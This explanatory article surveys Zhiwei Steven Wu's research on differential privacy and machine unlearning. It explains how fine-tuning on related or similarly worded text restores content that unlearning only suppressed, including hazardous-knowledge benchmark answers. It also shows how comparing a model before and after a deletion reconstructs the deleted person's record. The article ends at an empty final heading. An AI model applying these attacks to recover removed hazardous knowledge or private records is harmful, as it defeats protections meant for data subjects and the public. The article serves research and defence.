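# Zhiwei Steven Wu on Differential Privacy and Whether Unlearned Models Forget

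## Differential privacy as a limit on one record's influence

Zhiwei Steven Wu is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change an algorithm's output. Wu earned a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2017 under Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth. The computer science bibliography dblp also lists posts at Microsoft Research in New York and the University of Minnesota. Since 2024, Wu has co-authored papers showing that outsiders can recover data supposedly removed from a machine-learning model.

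Removal is hard because models memorize some of their training data closely enough that an outsider can detect or reproduce it. An attacker may try to determine whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference) or to recover the record's content (reconstruction). *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) explains memorization with a picture of a cat mislabeled "chair". A model trained on this picture can learn to answer "chair" for it, but a model trained only on the rest of the data would not. The difference between the two models' probabilities of answering "chair" is the picture's memorization score, a measure Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2020. Odd examples score high because nothing else in the data would lead a model to the same answer.

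Laws including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their data deleted. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) point out in *Remember What You Want to Forget* that it is unclear whether a company that erases someone's data must also do something about the models it trained on them. In one case, in January 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a California photo-storage company to delete both departed users' data and the models and algorithms it had derived from them. Retraining without the deleted records would remove their influence, but for a modern model that can take weeks and cost millions. Researchers are therefore looking for faster and cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can influence a model before anyone asks for the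 record to be removed.

### The guarantee

Let A be an algorithm that makes some random choices, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ R] + δ

Pr is a probability over the random choices of the algorithm; the data are fixed. A(D) is whatever the algorithm releases, which may be a single average or all the weights of a neural network. R can be any collection of outputs, for instance "all models that complete this sentence with Jane's phone number". One record may change a probability by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718, so a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare events in which this limit fails. If ε and δ were both 0, no record could have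 any effect, and the output would be useless. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped.

Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that a certain record was in the training data, and then sees the output of an algorithm with ε = 1 and δ = 0. By Bayes' rule, the observer's new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the output's probability with the record to its probability without it. The old odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is at most 2.718, so the new odds are at most 2.718 to 1. The observer's belief can therefore rise to at most 2.718/3.718, or about 73%, and fall to no less than about 27%. The upper limit is 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 88% at ε = 2. At ε = 10 it is so close to 100% that the guarantee gives little protection. These limits hold whatever else the observer knows, even if the observer knows every other record in the dataset.

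The same inequality limits memorization. If a model trained without the mislabeled cat would answer "chair" 1% of the time, a model trained with it at ε = 1 would answer "chair" at most 2.7% of the time.

### Later computation, groups and repeated releases

Later computation on the output cannot weaken the guarantee, provided it does not use the record itself. If g is such a computation, any event concerning g(A(D)) is also an event concerning A(D), so the inequality already covers it with the same ε and δ. This property, called post-processing, holds for any amount of computing power and outside data. It therefore covers fine-tuning (further training) on other data, which is how relearning recovers supposedly removed text from models whose developers had only suppressed it.

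The guarantee is much weaker for groups of records. Removing one record can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing 20 of someone's records one at a time can change it by up to e^(20ε). At ε = 1 that is e^20, roughly 485 million, which is too loose a bound to be useful. An observer could go from 50% confidence that the records were in the dataset to near certainty without violating it. The algorithm may not leak the group's data, but the theorem no longer rules out a leak. Protecting the 20 records together as well as ε = 1 protects one record would require ε = 0.05 for each.

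Costs also build up when the same data feed several releases. With δ = 0 the ε values simply add, and *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies the theory to the 2020 US census, describes how this lets policymakers treat privacy as a resource with a budget. Simple addition is often too pessimistic, though. The privacy losses of separate releases are partly random and partly cancel, and the "advanced composition" theorem takes advantage of this. If release m costs ε_m, then for any small extra allowance δ′ the total is

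√(2 ln(1/δ′) · Σ ε_m²) + Σ ε_m · (e^ε_m − 1)/(e^ε_m + 1)

The square-root term dominates when there are many releases, each with a small ε. For a thousand releases at ε = 0.01, simple addition gives a total of 10, while this formula gives only about 1.7 with δ′ at one in a million.

The theorem lets an analyst choose each new query based on earlier answers, but all the ε_m must be fixed before the analyst touches the data. Real analysis seldom works that way. An analyst may want to use the rest of the privacy budget on one precise final query if the early results are clear, or spread it over more queries if they aren't. The choice of ε_m then depends on earlier outputs, which depend on the data, so the original proof no longer applies.

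Justin Whitehouse, Aaditya Ramdas, Ryan Rogers and Wu repaired this in a paper for the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. As Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, set it out, the analyst fixes only the overall target, ε and δ, and then follows a stopping rule called a privacy filter. Before each step the analyst checks whether that step would push

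√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σ ε_m²) + ½ Σ ε_m²

above the target, and stops if it would. (This is the simple case, in which the single steps have no δ of their own worth counting.) For small costs the formula is practically the advanced one: the thousand releases come to 1.7 again. Rogers and others had introduced filters in 2016, but with constants too large for practical use. The newer proof measures progress by the sum of the squared costs and not by the number of queries, which makes it possible to apply bounds on random processes that hold at every moment at once, including a moment the analyst picks after looking at the results. The paper also gives "odometers", running upper bounds on the privacy spent so far for an analyst who has set no target. These are slightly looser if they are to hold tightly at all times. So full flexibility is nearly free, at least for an analyst who can name a total in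 advance.

### Unlearning, measured against a retrained model

The usual standard for whether a model has forgotten data is the model that would exist if the data had never been there. The data to be removed is the forget set F, and the rest of the training data D is the retain set, D∖F. An unlearning algorithm U takes the trained model A(D) and the forget set, and returns a new model. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) defines unlearning as exact if U's output has the same probability distribution as A(D∖F), the result of retraining on the retain set alone. The definition compares distributions because training is random, and retraining with different seeds gives different weights.

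Retraining from scratch meets this standard by construction, but occasionally there is a shortcut. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a model that is just the average of n numbers. Multiplying the average by n, subtracting the deleted numbers and dividing by how many are left gives exactly the average of the rest. This kind of subtraction doesn't work for neural networks, because each training step starts from weights shaped by all the earlier examples.

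Certified unlearning relaxes the standard from "the same" to "provably close". For every set R of possible models it requires

Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ

and the same inequality with the two sides swapped. Heuristic unlearning, by contrast, alters the model cheaply so that it seems to have forgotten, and comes with no proof. Exact and certified unlearning both concern the final model alone. An observer who has also kept the model from before the deletion, and can compare the two, is outside their scope.

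The inequality is nearly the one that defines differential privacy. Suppose the forget set F is a single record and U returns A(D) unchanged. Certified unlearning requires A(D) to lie within the factor e^ε (plus δ) of A(D∖F). Since D and D∖F differ by one record, this condition already holds if A is differentially private. A company with such a model could answer a deletion request by erasing the record from its files and leaving the model as it is.

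A developer could not keep doing nothing for long. After m deletion requests, the model is compared with one trained without all m records, and the bound for doing nothing is the group bound, e^(mε). At ε = 1, the bound is again a factor of 485 million by the twentieth request. To leave the model unchanged through m deletions at an overall ε of 1, a developer has to train at ε = 1/m from the start, which requires correspondingly more noise and reduces accuracy.

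Sekhari and colleagues compared unlearning methods that rely on differential privacy alone with one that uses the forget set. They measured deletion capacity, the largest number of records an algorithm can unlearn while its expected error on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible. For a dataset of n records and a model with d parameters, differential privacy alone allows on the order of n/√d deletions. The paper's own algorithm, which uses the forget set, allows at least on the order of n/d^(1/4). With a million records and ten thousand parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms, the capacities are 10,000 and 100,000 deletions, respectively.

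The gain comes from knowing which records to remove. When training ends, the algorithm stores the Hessian, a d-by-d table of the curvature of the average loss at the optimum. When deletion requests arrive, it uses this table and the deleted records to estimate the model that retraining would have produced, moves the current model to that estimate, and adds random noise to mask the remaining error. That error is of order (m/n)², whereas a method that ignores the requests has to mask the whole shift, of order m/n. Differential privacy is sufficient for certified unlearning but stricter than necessary, because it has to hide every record in advance, without knowing which ones will be deleted. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later closed a gap that the 2021 paper had left between the upper and lower bounds for differentially private methods.

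One reason for caution about the better algorithm is that its proof covers only convex losses, where training can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. The losses of neural networks aren't convex. The stored table also grows with the square of d, so a model with a billion parameters would need 10^18 entries. A more basic limit applies to every method. If the numbers in the averaging example are fair coin flips and every deletion request comes from a 1, the average of what remains is exactly right for the retain set but is a wrong estimate of the coin's chance of landing on 1. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems, no algorithm can delete more than a fixed fraction of the records and stay accurate, even if it keeps all the remaining data.

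### Records and facts

All of these definitions protect records, but people who ask for something to be forgotten often mean a fact. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that "unlearning" now refers to forgetting either one, and that researchers keep choosing the wrong tests as a result. They propose using "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and keeping "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behavior those examples represent. In their terms, exact and certified unlearning, as defined above, are both untraining.

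They illustrate the difference with a dataset of simple shapes, where the forget set is two circles and a star. Perfect untraining produces the model that would have resulted from training without those three examples. That model still recognizes the two circles, because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong, because few other stars do. Unlearning in the stricter sense would make the model fail on every circle and every star. The two goals coincide only if the forget set contains every example of the concept. They think untraining is the right goal for a request under privacy law. It is not enough for removing knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and in that case the developer may not be able to list the relevant examples.

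Differential privacy has the same boundary. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start, shows where it falls in practice. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). In *VaultGemma*, the post announcing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", while a fact that many sequences contain will generally be available to anyone who asks. This describes the principle fairly but is generous about the strength of the guarantee. VaultGemma has ε ≤ 2, which allows an answer with a 10% chance without the sequence to have a 74% chance with it. Actual leakage, which privacy audits try to measure, may be far lower.

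The bound weakens quickly when text is repeated. The VaultGemma Team (2025) reports in *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* that a document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records, so for seven copies of one sequence the group bound is e^14, about 1.2 million. This kind of guarantee gives no meaningful assurance to a person whose address appears on dozens of web pages. Sinha and McKenna themselves say it would be better to protect all of a user's data together when a developer can tell which data belong to whom.

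### What the noise costs a language model

The standard way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD, which modifies the usual step-by-step training. At each step, the algorithm takes a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the change in the weights that would best reduce the error on that example. It shrinks any gradient longer than a set length C down to C, to limit each example's influence, then averages the results and adds random noise from a bell curve. A training run takes thousands of these steps, and composition gives its total ε.

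Shrinking gradients and adding noise do the most damage to rare cases. Many examples move the model toward a common pattern, so their combined effect outweighs the noise, but an unusual example has only its own gradient. Privacy therefore suppresses some of the memorization that the model needs to get unusual cases right. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, prove for a small two-layer image network that DP-SGD raises the error on atypical examples well above the error on the data as a whole, and they confirm the pattern on standard sets of small images.

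VaultGemma is the clearest example of what it takes to train a language model with differential privacy. When it came out in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained this way from scratch, and Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) still used it as their case of private pretraining in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence. To reduce the effect of the noise, Google used about 518,000 sequences at each of 100,000 steps, on 2,048 chips. The VaultGemma Team then prompted the model with 50-token openings from about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50 tokens, exactly or nearly. They detected no memorization, whereas every earlier, non-private Gemma model showed some.

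The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. ARC-Easy tests school science, HellaSwag tests the ability to choose a sensible continuation for a scene, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. FactScore is the percentage of claims in a generated article that an automatic checker finds supported by the real Wikipedia article.

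| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | VaultGemma Team |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | VaultGemma Team |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | VaultGemma Team |
| FactScore, science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 | Ramesh and colleagues |
| FactScore, AI articles | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 | Ramesh and colleagues |

Google says private training now yields models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. Privacy doesn't explain the whole gap, since Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe. But Gemma 2 2B, which is twice VaultGemma's size and learned from the same data mixture, scores 50.3 on the science articles, so privacy probably explains most of the difference there.

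It takes less compute to pretrain normally and apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning on sensitive data. Ramesh and colleagues did this with GPT-J, an older open model, at ε = 8. On science topics, the privately fine-tuned model scored 53.5, compared with 56.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. On AI products that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained, it scored 31.6, compared with 37.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, and did no better than the original model, which scored 32.9. This method also leaves the pretraining data, which is by far the larger part, unprotected.

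Ramesh and colleagues found that a private model generates false facts, rather than none, when it has had too little chance to learn the true ones. Its predictions are flatter, with more of the probability on words that a non-private model would almost rule out. To measure how often a fact must recur to be learned despite the noise, they trained the small GPT-2 on invented facts of the form "the capital of X is Y", repeating each one between 1 and 60 times in every pass over the data, for 15 passes. Without privacy, one appearance per pass was enough. At ε = 30 it took 60. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, even those it had seen 900 times. VaultGemma, trained at a stricter ε but with far more data in each step, learned some general knowledge, so these thresholds are not universal. They do suggest that "many sequences" can mean a very large number, and that a developer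 who wants a model to learn uncommon facts from sensitive records will struggle to achieve this at an ε that protects anyone.

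## How heuristic unlearning suppresses text that can return

Private training lowers accuracy and retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers who want to remove text from a finished language model mostly rely on heuristic unlearning. The common methods briefly train the model further on the forget set, but to make that text less likely instead of more likely.

### Lowering the probability of each token

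A language model produces text one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and ordinary training raises the probability of the token that really came next. Gradient ascent takes the same training steps backwards. For a passage of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, it minimizes

(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

and so lowers the probability of each token given the ones before it. The logarithm has no lower limit, so nothing in the formula tells the training when to stop, and a long run damages unrelated text too. A common remedy, gradient difference, mixes in ordinary training on the retain set.

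Negative preference optimization (NPO) has a brake built in. It treats the forget set as a collection of answers that users disliked, and minimizes

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where r is the passage's probability under the current model divided by its probability before unlearning, and β sets how soon the brake takes hold. Working out the gradient shows that each step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r = 1 and the multiplier is 1, so the two methods begin identically. With β = 1, the multiplier is down to 0.18 once the passage is a tenth as likely as before.

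Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead changes the model's internal values. It retrains a few layers so that text from the forget set produces values close to a random vector there, while text from the retain set produces nearly the same values as before.

Gradient ascent and NPO can both stop a model from producing a passage. But lowering the probability of each token does not remove the associations between tokens, so a model that no longer starts a passage may still be able to finish it. Shengyuan Hu, Yiwei Fu, Wu and Virginia Smith, all at Carnegie Mellon, make this point in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), which they presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations.

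### Bringing back a name

The attacker in the paper can fine-tune the unlearned model, either because its weights are public or because a company sells fine-tuning as a service. The attacker does not have the original model or the whole forget set. The relearning text is either a part of the forget set that lacks the answers or public material on a related subject. For example, to keep the answers out, the researchers deleted every sentence containing the target words, or had GPT-4 write general background and made sure the text did not answer the test questions.

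Their simplest experiment uses lists of common English first names. They planted the pair "Anthony Mark" at several places in the lists and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, until it could recite them. They then unlearned a set of male names until the model produced the pair 0% of the time. For relearning, they cut each list off at "Anthony", so the model never practiced continuing with "Mark". To test it, they gave it 100 shuffled lists ending in "Anthony" and counted how often it continued with "Mark".

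| Relearning steps | Pair in the original data once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning had made both names less likely. As relearning made "Anthony" more likely again, "Mark" also became more likely, even though relearning never trained the model on "Mark". The effect depends heavily on repetition, which strengthens the original association between the names.

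### Book titles, Harry Potter and hazardous knowledge

TOFU is a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, unlearn 200 question-answer pairs about ten of these authors. The relearning text mentioned only one book by each author, and they tested for the others. When given a list to continue that began with "Promise by the Seine", the original model produced "Le Petit Sultan", the unlearned model produced "Tensor Law", and the relearned model produced "Le Petit Sultan" again.

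In the Harry Potter test, the researchers unlearned by fine-tuning on substitute answers. Their relearning text left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and the model then had to supply her name. On both benchmarks, the attack recovered the keywords more than 70% of the time when the unlearning was shallow, and less often when it was deeper. More relearning did not always help the attack, and on TOFU its success rate fell after 40 steps. One model that correctly answered "Hermione Granger" after 400 steps answered "Dolores Umbridge" after 1,600.

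Fine-tuning also brought back exact wording. The researchers made a model memorize paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, unlearned them, and then fine-tuned the model on general facts that GPT-4 wrote about the main characters. The output's overlap with the real text rose well above its post-unlearning level, most of all for gradient ascent and NPO. In one failed case, the model recited a memorized sentence from the wrong part of the excerpt.

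The last benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), tests hazardous knowledge. GPT-4 graded the model's answers from 1 to 10. With gradient ascent on all the model's weights, the average grade was 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after relearning.

A separate experiment used LoRA for unlearning, a technique that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. Gradient ascent lowered the model's score from 5.92 to 1.67, and relearning raised it to 5.2. With NPO, the score fell to 1 and rose to 5.08 after relearning. The paper concludes that LoRA makes unlearning easier to reverse, but these scores alone don't establish that.

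### Whether the content had ever left

During fine-tuning, the model might have inferred an answer from the relearning text, so the return of some content does not by itself prove that unlearning had failed to remove it. Researchers can check this by retraining a model without the forget set, fine-tuning it on the same relearning text for the same number of steps, and asking it the same questions. If this control model also gives the answers, the relearning text was enough to produce them, but if only the unlearned model does, its weights still held the information.

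Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the base model, which had not seen any benchmark data, on the relearning text alone. This was a simpler check than a retrained control, which they did not run. The model recovered 0% of the TOFU titles and 0% of the name pairs, and its overlap with the Harry Potter passages did not rise (0.145 before, 0.141 after, on a scale from 0 to 1). For the invented authors, this check is nearly as good as retraining, because the facts about them existed only in the benchmark. The base model differs from a retrained one only in that it never saw the retain set, which would have taught it the question-and-answer format.

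The paper reports no such check for WMDP or for Hermione's name. Llama-2's original training had already covered Harry Potter, so the name's return is weak evidence about whether the model retained anything from the particular passages in the forget set. It does show that the model still contained the fact, which matters to anyone who wants to remove the fact and not just the records.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, later ran the missing control on TOFU, with authors' full names as the target. A model retrained without the ten authors recovered 0% of the names at every checkpoint up to 47 steps, even though the same relearning text brought them back in unlearned models, so the inference holds for TOFU.

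Another experiment shows that a model can behave as if it had forgotten something and still relearn it faster. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages almost perfectly matched those of the English-only model. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The difference therefore lay in the weights, and testing outputs alone would not have revealed it.

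### Where the attack falls short

On WMDP multiple-choice questions, RMU cut accuracy from 51.8% to 30.9%, and relearning brought it back to 48.1%. But when the model had to write out its answers, relearning raised its score only from 1.89 to 2.24, because it mostly repeated a single token. Hu and colleagues got the score up to 4.84 by first setting the corrupted layer to zero, though this lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 40.3%. To do this, an attacker would need to know which layer the developer had altered.

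The experiments also exclude filters on prompts and outputs, which the paper calls a simple defense. A company that offers fine-tuning but screens every question could block a relearned model's answers, though not once it had published the weights. All the models had eight billion parameters or fewer. For one of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the common methods failed to remove the hazardous knowledge, so there was nothing to relearn.

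### Topic or wording

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* suggests that relearning works better when the text is related to what the model was meant to forget. Hu, Fu, Wu and Smith tested this more widely with Neil Kale and Pratiksha Thaker, preparing relearning texts of high, medium and low relevance for a benchmark called BLUR (Hu, Kale et al., 2025). After unlearning by gradient ascent, the model's answers to Harry Potter questions had an overlap of 0.29 with the original model's answers. Relearning on text about Harry Potter himself raised the overlap to 0.49, and text about wizards and magic raised it to 0.35, but "Lorem ipsum" filler left it at 0.29.

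Yoon and colleagues object that the texts differed in length. BLUR trains for a fixed number of passes, so a longer text gets more training steps. When they gave every text the same number of steps and took the best score during training, relevant text lost most of its advantage, and on Harry Potter even the filler did about as well as relevant text.

They propose that similar syntax matters more than topic in bringing back unlearned text. Their TOFU test asked for authors' full names in a fixed form ("What is the full name of the author born in …?"). One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, and another contained the full-name question about different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set recovered no names, while training on the second brought names back within a few updates. The same happened with NPO and SCRUB.

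They think unlearning acts mostly on the wording that all the answers share, such as "The full name of the author is", and too little on the names. Fine-tuning on any text with the same wording then lets the model produce the names again. They tested this by using GPT-4o to rephrase the forget set in many ways before unlearning. With the rephrased set, no names came back after 50 unlearning steps, and the model kept more of its other knowledge (an average score of 0.31 on the retain set, up from 0.16).

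The TOFU comparison is convincing for questions that follow a rigid template, but syntax can't explain all relearning. In the 2024 paper's WMDP test, relearning on relevant text in English raised multiple-choice accuracy from 24.7% to 47.8%. Relevant text in German, which shares the topic but little of the wording, raised it to 43.8%, and gibberish raised it only to 25.1%. The names experiment instead supports the role of syntax, since English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so only 9% of the time. Both kinds of similarity probably help, in proportions that depend on the data. This matters to companies that sell fine-tuning, because screening customers' data by topic would miss harmless-looking questions whose syntax is similar to that of the unlearned text.

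### Methods built to resist relearning

Several groups have tried to make recovery harder, each based on a different explanation of why it is easy. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, found that small changes to a model's weights can undo unlearning done with NPO. To counter this, they used sharpness-aware minimization, which computes at each step the small weight change that would best restore the forgotten content, and trains the model to keep that content forgotten even under that change.

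In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary unlearning suppresses the whole forget set through one shared mechanism, so that undoing the suppression for some of the data undoes it for all. They split the forget set into parts A, B and C. They first unlearn A while actively retaining B and C, then unlearn A and B while retaining C, and finally unlearn all three. Fine-tuning on C should then leave the earlier suppression of A in place.

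Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at the directions in which a model's internal values vary. A few directions account for most of the variation, and unlearning mostly changes those. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that relearning reverses in one direction is about

1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance in that direction, T the number of relearning steps and c a constant. If relearning has reversed 95% of the change in one direction, it has reversed only about 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore moves the unlearning into low-variance directions. It works best together with an earlier technique, CIR, that filters the high-variance directions out of each training update.

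The table shows accuracy on WMDP multiple-choice questions, where random guessing scores about 25%. The models and attacks differ between papers, so only rows from the same source are comparable. "MLP Breaking" is an unlearning method that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values.

| Method | Relearning text | Before relearning | After relearning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
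| NPO | 60 samples from the forget set | 26% | 63% | Fan and colleagues |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | same | 26% | 55% | Fan and colleagues |
| RMU | Part C, tested on part A | not given | 43% | Qian and colleagues |
| RMU, layered | same | not given | 26% | Qian and colleagues |
| MLP Breaking | 80% of the forget set, tested on the rest | 27.3% | 55.8% | Xiao and colleagues |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | same | 20.2% | 37.2% | Xiao and colleagues |
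| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | same | 25.9% | 31.6% | Xiao and colleagues |

Sharpness-aware training slows recovery but doesn't stop it. With 20 samples, it held accuracy to 30%, compared with 43% for plain NPO. With 60 samples, accuracy reached 55%, and the advantage over plain NPO narrowed to 8 points. Xiao and colleagues found the method's benefits inconsistent, and *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports a "catastrophic collapse" under relearning when it is combined with NPO. Layered unlearning protects in only one direction. An attacker who had part A got 50% on part C, compared with 45% without the layers. Fine-tuning on raw text instead of multiple-choice questions also weakened layered unlearning, raising the 26% in the table to 36%.

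The MCU result is the strongest in the table, and the unlearned model kept almost all of its general knowledge (64.7% on a broad exam, against 65.1% for the original model). But the evaluation covered only relearning, not adversarial prompts or model compression, either of which might also bring content back. Relearning is a sensible attack to put first, since *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still found it much more effective than prompt attacks.

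Lee and colleagues came closest to retraining with UNDO, which unlearns, damages all the weights by shrinking them and adding noise, and then trains the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute. It also needs labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which may matter more than the reduced compute to a developer who can't find every relevant document. However, UNDO matched retraining on small models and artificial tasks, and needing more than half the compute removes much of the reason to avoid retraining.

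### The contrast with post-processing

All these defenses make particular attacks slower or less successful. Differential privacy would limit every such attack, because fine-tuning on other data is post-processing. The main text of *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* does not invoke differential privacy, so this comparison is an inference from the definition, not a finding of the paper.

At ε = 1, a relearned model could produce a passage from its training data at most 2.7 times as often (plus δ) as a model trained without the passage and fine-tuned in the same way. This limit held for any number of steps and any relearning text not drawn from the passage. Gradient ascent and NPO provide no such limit, which is why unlearned models could return names that the retrained control never produced.

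The names experiment also shows where the guarantee would help least. The pair that appeared once did not come back even without differential privacy, while the pair that appeared seven times came back every time. If those seven appearances were in separate records, the group bound at ε = 1 would be a factor of about 1,100, which is too loose to give much protection.

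## What a deletion reveals when both models are visible

Retraining without the forget set prevents relearning because the new model holds nothing that fine-tuning could bring back. But an outsider who has kept the old model can compare it with the new one, which can expose the deleted record.

*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) showed this for some of the simplest models in use. Martin Bertran and Shuai Tang wrote it with Jamie Morgenstern, Wu, and Wu's doctoral advisers, Kearns and Roth. Their attacker knows a model's coefficients before and after one person's deletion and has a sample of similar public data, but has never seen the training set.

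### Recovering a record from two regressions

Linear regression predicts a number y from a list of features x as a weighted sum, xᵀβ, and chooses the coefficients β that minimize the sum of squared errors on the training data. Let (x, y) be the record to delete, where x ends in a 1 so that the last coefficient is the intercept. The model trained with the record has coefficients β⁺, and the model retrained without it has coefficients β⁻. X is the table of everyone's features and Y is the column of their outcomes, both including the deleted record, and C = XᵀX.

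The best coefficients for the full data satisfy

Cβ⁺ = XᵀY

Deleting the record subtracts its contribution from both sides, so the retrained model satisfies

(C − xxᵀ)β⁻ = XᵀY − yx

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻)x

The bracket on the right is a single number, the retrained model's error on the deleted record, so the right-hand side is the person's features multiplied by that error. Because the last entry of x is 1, the last entry of the product is the error itself. Dividing the product by the error gives x, and adding the error to the retrained model's prediction gives y.

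The line through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) has slope 1 and intercept 0. Adding the point (2, 5) changes the best-fit line to slope 2.5 and intercept −0.5, so the difference between the models is (1.5, −0.5). For the three points, C is the table [[5, 3], [3, 3]], and multiplying it by the difference gives (6, 3). Dividing by the last entry, 3, gives (2, 1), so x = 2. The retrained line predicts 2 there, and adding the same last entry gives y = 5.

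Bertran and colleagues include an extra divisor in the equation, which is correct if C excludes the deleted record. The divisor cancels when the attacker divides by the last entry.

The attacker can use the equation unless the retrained model predicts the deleted record perfectly, which makes the two models identical, or with an error so small that rounding hides it. The size of the error doesn't otherwise matter, so an ordinary record is nearly as exposed as an odd one, whereas memorization mostly endangers odd records.

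### Public data in place of the private table

An attacker can't compute C, because it depends on everyone's private features. But its entries are sums of products such as age times hours worked, and the averages of these products are about the same in any large sample from the same population, so the attacker can estimate C from public data. If the public sample and the training set differ in size, every entry is off by about the same factor. That factor cancels in the division that gives x, but to get y the attacker also needs to know roughly how many records the training set had.

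The researchers tested the attack on 2018 income data for three states from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. They split the data into a private and a public part. For each private record, they deleted it, fully retrained the model and tried to reconstruct the record. For ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients, the reconstructions were almost perfect, even though the attack ignored the penalty. These models explained only about 30% of the variation in income.

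The researchers ran a leading membership inference attack on single linear models for the same data, and it did barely better than guessing at whether a person was in it. But an attacker with both models could reconstruct nearly all of that person's record.

Most other models have no exact formula for the effect of a deletion, but there is a good approximation:

n · H(β⁺ − β⁻) ≈ −(gradient of the loss on the deleted record)

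Here n is the number of training records and H is the Hessian, the matrix describing the loss's curvature, which the attacker again estimates from public data. For a linear classifier, the gradient is a multiple of the record's features. The unlearning algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues uses nearly the same step to estimate the retrained model from a deleted record. The attack reverses this step, working from the retrained model back to the record.

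Bertran and colleagues used this approximation to reconstruct handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small color photos. The reconstructions resembled the deleted images more closely than the best match a simpler attack found among the public images. The approximation was less reliable on the income data. For one type of classifier (support vector machines on transformed features), the attack did only about as well as the simpler one.

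All the targets were linear models, some of which used a fixed transformation of the features, so the results don't carry over directly to a deep network retrained from scratch. *ReTrace*, a later paper, attacks large deep models, but it relies on the traces that imperfect unlearning methods leave behind.

The experiments also delete one record at a time. If a company deletes several people's records in one retraining, the same algebra gives the attacker only a weighted sum of their features, which can't be separated without more information. Collecting several requests before retraining is therefore a simple precaution for regression models, though it doesn't guarantee privacy.

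### Recovering text from two language models

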